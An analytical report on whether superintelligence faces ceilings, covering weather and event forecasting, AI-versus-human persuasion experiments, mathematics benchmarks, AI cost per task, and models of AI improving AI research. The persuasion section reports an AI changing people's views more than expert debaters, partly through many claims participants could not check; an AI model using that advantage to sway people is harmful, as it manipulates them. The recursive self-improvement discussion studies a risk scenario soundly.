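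Vonich and Hakim (2026) now say their later work casts doubt on the 30-day result as evidence of a longer limit. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, they left the starting state alone and adjusted the network itself to fit each ten-day stretch of weather. This reduced the error by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent from adjusting the starting state for the same dates. A separate adjustment for each day of the forecast reduced it by 87 per cent. They cannot say where real correction ends and overfitting begins, which is when a model matches one particular stretch of weather without capturing anything general.

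GraphCast may also be the wrong kind of model for testing Lorenz's idea. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models usually lack the effect he described. In simulations based on physics, the tiniest disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but in the AI models they grow no faster than large ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast changes. One version of Pangu-Weather forecasts 24 hours ahead at each step, and another forecasts one hour ahead. Errors in the one-hour version grow much more as Lorenz described, and its forecasts stay useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version.

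A model that lacks this effect can't show that the atmosphere lacks it too. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may only weakly influence large weather systems. This is possible, but their experiments don't establish it. Lorenz's limit therefore still looks plausible, though its exact length is uncertain.

According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, one earlier estimate was that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. AI models now do it well with about forty. The estimate assumed a method that looks for a past day closely resembling today, whereas neural networks learn general patterns. People had mistaken a limit on that method for a limit on forecasting. Machines already forecast the weather far better than a person could without them, but a superintelligence that relied on today's instruments might extend forecasts by only a few days.

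### Elections and other events

There is no equivalent formula for elections or wars, so nobody can calculate how predictable they are. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without resembling a separate species. They argue that some tasks have a high irreducible error, meaning that chance would often make even a perfect performer wrong. They suspect that people are already near the limit of how well elections and wars can be predicted.

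Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. A reader's comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, quotes the prediction.

Irreducible error makes it hard to tell good forecasters apart. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, given everything anyone could know beforehand. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and has an expected score of

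0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 60 per cent has an expected Brier score of 0.22, only 0.01 worse than one who says 70 per cent. A much better forecaster would therefore win by small margins, and it would take many questions to show the difference. In practice nobody knows the true chances, so nobody knows the best possible score.

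The forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament for AI systems between January and April 2026, with questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of the ten best of the 173 bots with those of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. It hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. On a scale where zero means equal skill, the bot team scored −1.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025 a bot team had scored −20.03, so the professionals' lead had almost disappeared.

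Nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. Combining forecasts helped the bots somewhat, since the best bot on its own scored −4.51 against the professional team. The test was too small to show which team was better, and halving the uncertainty would take about four times as many questions.

ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with people on an ongoing basis, has produced a similar result. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the best language model on it in October 2025 had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the 0.081 of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from them. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on questions from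 prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. But the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. It planned to collect new forecasts from them in autumn 2026.

People also did slightly better in one of the 2026 Metaculus Cups, an open contest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that two humans finished ahead of an AI from the company Preseen.

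Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, because machines have matched trained people without clearly passing them. This is only weak evidence that people are near the limit, since any machine that surpasses people must first match them, as chess engines did in the 1990s. If people are near the limit, AI forecasts should stay about as good as theirs for several years while AI keeps improving at other tasks.

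### Persuasion

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, says that Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. This is premature for forecasting, but the evidence on persuasion is stronger. It comes mainly from four experiments, involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) first reported in June in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

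In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated it again. Some of the human persuaders were ordinary people, and others had advanced through a tournament of 1,154 contestants. There were also professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, and 56 debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

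| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament contestants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours being coached with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI.

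The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and limited its messages to about the same length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and participants mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

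The tie is good evidence that the AI chose its arguments no better than a champion debater. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the best people may already argue almost as well as a short exchange of text allows. But machines aren't limited by how fast people can type and recall facts, and speed alone could be enough to make a machine superintelligent.

The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could change what people do. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years.

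Hackenburg and colleagues later tested how long the effects lasted. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. There was no lasting effect on donations. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect that persists for months is unlikely to come from participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This is a fair reply to a common criticism, but the AI's remaining lead over the human persuaders is only 1.5 points.

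These experiments don't directly test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs something, but many people are glad to support a children's charity. The participants had also agreed to take part and were talking to strangers by text. A trusted friend or an experienced salesperson in the same room might do better than the canvassers did, and the AI might do worse at getting someone to hand over their savings. The literal prediction therefore remains open, but the experiments do show that it is possible to be more persuasive in text than skilled people were.

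### Mathematics

Mathematics involves no luck and no missing measurements, so it is a good place to look for a ceiling on reasoning. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, with the hardest in Tier 4. The version released in June 2026 has 43 Tier 4 problems, according to systems-analysis.ru, and Epoch bases its main scores on the 41 that it keeps private. High-school mathematics still challenged AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving extremely hard problems meant only for top human experts, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*.

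A system that solved every Tier 4 problem would get the highest possible score. It would probably outdo any single mathematician, because the problems come from many specialised fields. But someone already knew the answer to each problem, so Tier 4 can't show whether a machine can go beyond what mathematicians collectively know or tell which questions are worth asking.

Unsolved problems are a better test of whether machines can outdo people. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. It includes 68 of the 652 that were still open on a website devoted to his problems, chosen for interest and difficulty. To solve one, an AI has to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Each system gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. Of the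 five systems tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent.

Nobody had solved any of these problems when Bloom selected them, so the human score was zero by design. By 29 October, eight weeks after the launch, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of them as solved. This count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it doesn't measure what machines can do alone, but it suggests that many of the problems could be solved with a bigger budget, more attempts or some human guidance.

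An unsolved problem isn't necessarily one that many people have tried. Epoch AI, introducing another set of open problems, notes that it is often unclear how hard people had worked on the Erdős problems that AI solved first, or how much those problems matter. Developers can also choose which successes to announce. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results on problems that it says had seen no progress for at least ten years, but a selection of successes can't show how often the system failed. Adamczewski and Bloom avoid this difficulty by giving every system the same problems and budget.

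Some individual results are still impressive. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that by July 2026 AI systems had made significant contributions to research without human help. Its example is the unit distance problem, Erdős's question of how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart.

These tests leave out much of what mathematicians do, such as inventing a theory that makes a whole class of problems easy. Progress on set problems may not carry over to that work, which is much harder to score. But there is no sign of a ceiling near human level, since machines are already proving theorems that people had missed.

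### Where the ceilings come from

The best people are sometimes close to a ceiling, but not in most of these cases:

| Task | Best machines compared with best people | What limits further gains |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Slightly better | The task, since perfect play is a draw |
| Chess | Far better | The task, at least from the normal starting position |
| Weather | Far better | Missing data, and perhaps the atmosphere itself |
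| World events | About equal | Unclear, though chance and missing data both matter |
| Persuasion by text | Better | Unclear, but people were limited by their speed |
| Mathematics | At expert level on set problems, uneven on open ones | No ceiling in sight |

Limits caused by missing data are less permanent than limits inherent in the task. A superintelligence could gather more data by designing better instruments, commissioning more surveys or running its own experiments, though in a chaotic system each extra day of forecast would be harder to achieve than the last.

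A machine that could only draw at checkers could still be called superintelligent. Limits on forecasting matter more because so much planning depends on it. If world events are as unpredictable as Narayanan and Kapoor think, elections and wars would often surprise even a superintelligence. It might still respond to them much better than people do, just as someone who reacts quickly enough can keep a broom balanced on a fingertip without being able to predict which way it will start to fall.

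## Whether human minds remain the cheaper option

A machine that outperforms people can still lose work to them if it costs too much. In economic terms, Dennett's claim that the world already has plenty of minds implies that nobody will pay for artificial minds while human ones do the same work for less. Electricity for a device that used as little power as the brain would cost less than a cent an hour, but an employer has to pay a person's whole wage. The fair comparison is therefore between that wage and the full cost of getting the same work from a machine.

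### Cost per completed task

A machine's advertised price leaves out the attempts that fail and the time someone spends checking the results. The cost per completed task includes both:

cost per completed task = (price of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

In an invented example, a system charges $50 to attempt a job that takes a person five hours. An expert spends $100 worth of time checking each result, and half the attempts succeed. Each success then costs an average of ($50 + $100) / 0.5 = $300. A person paid $100 an hour would cost $500, so the system is cheaper even though it fails half the time.

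Dividing by the success rate seems to assume that the buyer can keep trying until an attempt works. Retrying often won't help, because a system that fails at a job once may fail at it every time. The buyer can instead try the machine once and hand the job to a person if it fails, which costs $150 plus half of $500, or $400 on average. With either approach, the machine is worth using whenever an attempt and a check together cost less than the success rate multiplied by the person's price. A more serious weakness of the formula is that it assumes checking catches every failure, when one missed error in a contract could cost more than the machine ever saved.

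The length of the job also matters. Suppose the prices of attempts and checks rise in proportion to length, and the chance of success halves with every extra five hours:

| Length of job | Success rate | Machine | Machine, if attempts were free | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 50% | $300 | $200 | $500 |
| 10 hours | 25% | $1,200 | $800 | $1,000 |
| 15 hours | 12.5% | $3,600 | $2,400 | $1,500 |

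The machine stops being cheaper once a job takes about 8.7 hours. Free computing would only move that point to 11.6 hours, because someone would still have to check all the failures. If the success rate halved with every ten hours of job length instead of every five, the ten-hour job would cost $600. Better reliability would therefore make more difference than cheaper chips. The machine may do better on real jobs, since a manager can often split a long one into parts and check each part as it arrives.

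### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, produced the best-known measurements of how AI models' success rates fall as tasks get longer. Its researchers timed experts on software and research tasks, then ran AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time human experts need for tasks that the model completes half the time, though the model itself may take only minutes. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

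In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and most of the results fell within the earlier margins of error. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring longer horizons.

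These horizons describe a narrow range of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that all the original tasks involved software or research, and that AI's abilities vary greatly between types of task. Many employers would also want a success rate well above half. METR also publishes 80 per cent horizons, which are shorter. The invented machine has a 50 per cent horizon of five hours but an 80 per cent horizon of about an hour and a half.

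Success on tests may not carry over to a workplace. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a trial from November 2026 in which Epoch gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Their work may still have been useful, but someone would have had to correct it, and a time horizon doesn't include the cost of correction or any other cost.

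### Ord's hourly rates

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked whether the cost of running AI agents was growing faster than the length of the tasks they could complete. If agents manage tasks three times as long each year and cost three times as much to run, their cost relative to human labour stays the same. If their costs grow faster, they become less competitive even as they become more capable. Ord compares this to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible but not what is practical. His concern was reasonable because, over seven years, models had grown about 4,000 times larger and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task, though efficiency had also improved a great deal.

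He couldn't use METR's total spending, because METR keeps a model running until more computing stops helping, and often well beyond that point. Instead he used a METR chart showing how each model's horizon grew as it spent more. He then calculated an hourly cost, which is the price of attempting a task at the model's 50 per cent horizon divided by the hours a person would need for it. Each model has a cheapest point, after which longer tasks cost more per hour.

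| | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (90-minute tasks) |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |

These are prices per attempt, and half the attempts fail. At $350 an hour, o3 costs $525 to attempt a 90-minute task, or $1,050 per success, before any checking. The engineer would charge $180. GPT-5 costs $480 per success on a two-hour task, twice the human price. Grok 4 costs about $26 per successful hour even near its limit, so a buyer could spend a lot on checking and still pay less than the engineer's $120 an hour.

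Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical use to lag further and further behind METR's trend. But he had few models and didn't plot their costs against their release dates. He was also puzzled by how expensive OpenAI's models looked. METR had estimated their prices from those of an older model, o1, and Ord thinks the true costs could be several times lower, which would put GPT-5 well below the engineer's price.

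Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that spending per task can rise because developers use more compute on the same task, or because models do larger tasks, which need more compute just as they need more of a person's time. Redwood thinks most recent progress probably doesn't come from an unsustainable increase in compute on the same task. Ord's hourly rate already accounts for larger tasks, because it divides by the length of the task. However, his chart shows only what each model cost at one moment, and prices change.

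### Falling prices for old abilities

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that Ord's analysis misses how quickly each ability gets cheaper, because all the models he compared were among the best available when they came out. Developers can later train smaller models to imitate larger ones, and newer models often need fewer tokens to reach the same answer. On FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch estimates that the cost of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that cost $50,000 when a machine could first do it would cost $500 two years later.

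Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year, although much of AI's overall progress came from models that cost more to run. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that costs fell faster, by thirteenfold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In their most striking example, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a set of difficult science questions fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

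Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls 66 per cent a quarter at first, but only 32 per cent a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, and the cost of producing the ability falls more slowly than its price.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower decline, using 21,024 posted prices and a scale of ability built from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token for models of equal ability fell about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models going on sale at similar prices. Half of the decline occurred in two months, and the price for equal ability did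 not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

The first version of the study, from August, reported a faster decline in the price per token, as well as a result for the price per completed task. It included August 2026, the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. Among the 203 models present in both July and August, the median price change was zero, so most of that month's apparent fall came from the change of source. In the November version, Zhu removed August and withdrew the result per completed task. The central estimate for the price per task now rises or falls depending on the method and the months covered, and every margin of error includes no change. The main problem is that the number of tokens each model uses per task was available only for the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume it was the same in earlier months.

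The estimates of a thirteenfold annual fall and a 40 per cent one measure different things. Roodman and Bye track the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score, including any saving from shorter answers, whereas Zhu tracks the price per token of everything on sale. The result also depends on which models are included. For 56 models with records of actual use in 2025, Zhu's index fell about sevenfold in a year, or more than twentyfold when weighted by use. Benchmarks may also overstate how capable cheap models are. Epoch AI reported that the price per token fell by between 9 and 900 times a year, but later said those figures were probably unusually vulnerable to developers tuning their models to the tests.

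None of these figures includes the cost of human checking. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that the full cost of open-ended work, including retries and human approval, will fall much more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. This is probably right, since experts' hourly rates don't fall thirteenfold each year. Machines already do some of the checking in software and mathematics, and they may do so in other fields. Another reader noted that AI companies lose money, so today's prices may not cover their costs. If so, some prices will have to rise, though only a very large subsidy could explain a thirteenfold fall every year.

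### Prices at the frontier

Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an Epoch estimate that the cost of training frontier models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Developers can spread that cost over all their customers, so with enough customers it needn't make each task more expensive.

Posted prices for the newest models have recently fallen. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists both models at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* puts Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut its own rates by 20 per cent, to the same prices. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5 per cent of the cost per task. Since both models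 have the same token prices, nearly all of that difference must come from how many tokens they use. OpenAI ran the comparison with Fable at its most expensive setting, so the exact figure deserves some suspicion, but price per token is clearly a poor guide to the cost of a finished job.

Epoch AI thinks a shortage of computing power may soon push up the price of the best models again, while most users move to smaller ones. Ord would then be right about the newest abilities, even if older ones kept getting cheaper.

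### Comparative advantage

People may keep paid work even if machines become better and faster at everything, because of comparative advantage. The economist David Ricardo used this idea in 1817 to explain why a country can gain from trade with a less productive one. The gain depends on how much of one thing each side gives up to produce another.

Suppose a machine can review 100 contracts or plan 10 lessons in an hour, while a person can review one contract or plan one lesson. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to plan one lesson, it could review ten contracts, while a person could review only one. If people plan the lessons and machines review the contracts, more of both get done. If a contract review sells for $5, the machine can earn $500 an hour reviewing contracts. Its owner therefore won't use it to plan lessons for less than $50 each, so a person can charge up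 to $50 an hour for planning them.

The theory of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people can live on what they earn. If more machines drove the price of a review down to 5 cents, a machine could plan lessons for 50 cents each, and nobody could charge more than 50 cents an hour for planning them. The person would still have a comparative advantage in lessons. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in some kind of work after the tractor arrived, but that work was worth less than the cost of feeding them.

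Wages therefore depend heavily on how scarce machine time is. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises an estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as about 145 to 750 million full-time employees, compared with a world workforce of over 3.5 billion. But the same chips could run billions of agents based on more efficient open models. Epoch AI also found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, even frontier agents would work more total hours than people within a year or two after 2027. Wages needn't collapse, because demand for machine work may also grow and some customers will pay extra for a human teacher or nurse.

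Comparative advantage is a poor reason to expect that nobody will build superintelligence. In the example, people plan lessons because the machines are fully occupied with work that pays more. The machines earn $500 an hour, which makes them a good investment. Everyone could have a job even if superintelligent machines did all the most valuable work.

### Work that no person can do

The comparison with wages also doesn't work for the tasks that distinguish a superintelligence from a cheap employee. If no person or team can do a job, the human success rate is zero, so the human cost per completed task is undefined. A buyer then compares the machine's price with the value of the result. A drug company might expect to earn $1 billion from a molecule that its chemists can't design. If a machine cost $10 million per attempt and succeeded one time in twenty, each success would cost $200 million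 on average. That is far more than the chemists' salaries, but still $800 million less than the company expects to earn.

The trial on unsolved Erdős problems is a small real example of how the costs compare. GPT-6 Astra's two solutions cost at most $10,200 each, including the cost of its failures, and checking added almost nothing. The same sum might pay a mathematician for a month or two, with no guarantee of a proof.

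This argument has limits, because people can often get much the same benefit in another way. A city that can't predict earthquakes can strengthen its buildings, and a prediction is then worth only the protection it adds. Investors also have to pay for a superintelligence before they know what it can do. Even so, cheap human labour doesn't settle whether the investment is worthwhile.

### What trend would support the sceptics

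High prices for new abilities may only delay the point at which machines become as cheap as people. Suppose a machine first manages some job at 100 times the human price. If its cost then falls tenfold a year, it will match the human price in two years. If the cost falls 40 per cent a year, as in Zhu's index, matching it will take nine years. People will remain cheaper permanently only if the cost stops falling while the machine is still more expensive.

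The sceptics would therefore need to see the AI cost per completed task, including checking and repairs, level off above the human price for work of fixed difficulty and stay there for several years as new models came out. An early sign would be a growing gap between falling benchmark prices and flat workplace costs, particularly if human checking made up most of the remaining cost. It would also help their case if each new generation of agents, on the hardest tasks it could do, cost more per hour of equivalent human work than the last and took longer to become affordable.

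Nobody yet publishes a regular comparison of what people and AI agents cost for the same work. Zhu recommends measuring the tokens used per task every month, which would provide the machine side of the comparison. Employers could provide the rest by giving the same jobs to staff and to new agents several times a year and recording how many hours people spend checking and correcting the results.

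## Whether AI that improves AI can get past the limits

AI research is one of the jobs that machines might take over, and it affects all the others. Forecasts that chips, data or money will run out mostly assume that people will keep doing the research at roughly the present pace. If machines did it faster, they might find methods that need less of all three, and then use those methods to build better AI researchers.

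In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that a machine able to design better machines wouldn't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good thought there would "unquestionably" be one, but each new design may be harder to find than the last, and research needs things besides intelligence, such as chips for experiments.

A note for METR (2026) by two of the same researchers found that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback from better AI to AI research, while others mean AI that improves itself without human help or at an ever-increasing rate. The weakest kind of feedback already exists. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, cut the time needed to train a language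 model by 1 per cent. Doubling training speed would take about seventy such gains. The dispute is over whether progress could keep accelerating even if developers added no more people or chips.

### How fast the loop would run

Suppose a developer has a fixed stock of chips and hands all its research to AI. Let S be the quality of its software, measured by how much work the same chips can do, and let E be all the research effort that has ever gone into improving it. The standard model assumes that

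S = E^r

in suitable units, so each doubling of cumulative effort buys r doublings of software quality. The speed of the loop follows in three steps:

1. To double S, the developer has to multiply E by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
2. Each time S doubles, the same chips do twice as much research in a month.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

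If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2 days | 1.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 7 years | 27 years |
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 5,800 years | 9,000 years |

Ten doublings would let the same chips do about a thousand times as much work. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and slows but never stops if r is below 1. At r = 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 4.6 years, so it has to stop applying before then.

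The top and bottom rows are the ends of the range used in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). The paper's central estimate was 1.2. A LessWrong reader worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence that the estimates narrow down the forecast. That seems fair, given a range of 15 months to nine thousand years.

Other estimates also fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho put r at about 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Cunningham and colleagues get roughly 1 for language models, because each year the compute needed to reach a given ability has fallen to about a third of what it was, while research effort has roughly tripled. But they also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, which would raise r to about 2.1.

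### Thorstad on ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad wrote the fullest critique of Good's argument, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He disputes the claim that self-improvement will accelerate for long enough to make machines far more intelligent than humans. One of his main reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the usual rate of progress in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

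This example supports Thorstad's argument less than it seems to. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of research effort, and over the same period the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That implies an r of about 5, so if chips had been able to design their own successors, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. For the American economy as a whole, however, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of only about 0.3. Thorstad is right that ideas usually get harder to find, but whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly that happens, and AI software could resemble either chips or the wider economy.

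He also argues that the slowest part of a process holds back the rest, and that chips are approaching physical limits. He notes that decades of exponential growth in computing brought only steady gains at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. This matters because r measures efficiency, and a thousandfold gain in efficiency may bring a much smaller gain in ability.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

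Chollet's 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", argues that most of our problem-solving ability lies in tools and culture, so a very clever person who grew up alone in the jungle would achieve little. Building a human-level AI takes a whole civilisation. No individual could do it, and he expects that no single AI will be able to build a better one either. He adds that self-improving systems are already common, such as money that earns more money and science that produces better instruments for science, but that they run into bottlenecks and their progress ends up roughly linear.

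Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and in three days surpassed what people had learned about the game over many centuries. He also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together online. A group can know more than any of its members and still waste most of its brainpower on coordination.

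AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the general claim that no single system can outdo a civilisation's accumulated work. But a program can play millions of games of Go at little cost, and the winner of each game is known immediately. An AI researcher often has to train a new network to find out whether it is better, and that can take thousands of chips.

They also disagree about what the history of science shows. Chollet observes that progress has been linear even though the number of scientists has grown enormously, which, if correct, would count against the loop. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent progress has been linear, but blames human bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to hinder a single machine. He also replies that people have found ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy has grown exponentially. But physics has no agreed unit of progress, so whether its progress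 has been linear is partly a matter of judgement.

Chollet says our brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky suggests that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but their computers didn't speed up, progress might be 50 times faster. That would require no more than about 2 per cent of the original working time to go on things that can't speed up, such as waiting for experiments. Yudkowsky notes that researchers could plan smaller experiments, but 2 per cent still looks low.

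### Benthall on missing data

Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) starts from Bostrom's formula, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If a system supplies the effort itself and the resistance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If the resistance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear. These cases correspond to r = 1 and r = 0.5 in the standard model. When r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Linear growth would still pass any fixed level eventually, but without an explosion.

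Benthall then asks how a machine could get better at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. He describes an ideal reasoner that starts with some expectations about the world and revises them as evidence comes in. It could improve in four ways:

- **Accuracy.** It could carry out the calculation more exactly, but nothing beats a perfect calculation.
- **Speed.** It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
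- **Starting expectations.** It has no intelligent way to improve these without evidence, because they are whatever it believed before seeing any.
- **Data.** It could learn from better data, but it has to get them from the outside world.

A machine that only rewrites its own code would therefore soon run out of ways to predict better. This argument is convincing for a machine cut off from the world, and weather forecasting is a good example of how missing data can limit prediction. But Benthall doesn't show that present systems are close to his limits on accuracy and speed. Developers have also found, by experiment, network designs that learn far more from the same data, which in his terms means better starting expectations. An AI system could find such designs the same way.

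A machine that improves itself can also gather new data by ordering measurements or running tests, and in mathematics and programming it can write its own practice problems and check the answers. Benthall says his argument isn't decisive, because the difficulty of getting data depends on the machine's surroundings. The need for data would probably slow self-improvement most in subjects such as medicine, where an experiment can take years.

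### Whether experiments need more chips

Most models of AI improving AI simplify the role of compute. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI can replace human researchers but leaves the chips needed for experiments to later work. If research needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, a million automated researchers with the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

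Whitfill and Wu looked for evidence in how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. A developer that could replace some of its researchers' thinking with more experiments would have bought much more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this response as the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute.

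If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, and the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips eventually limits the research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that even a fixed number of human researchers would cause one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

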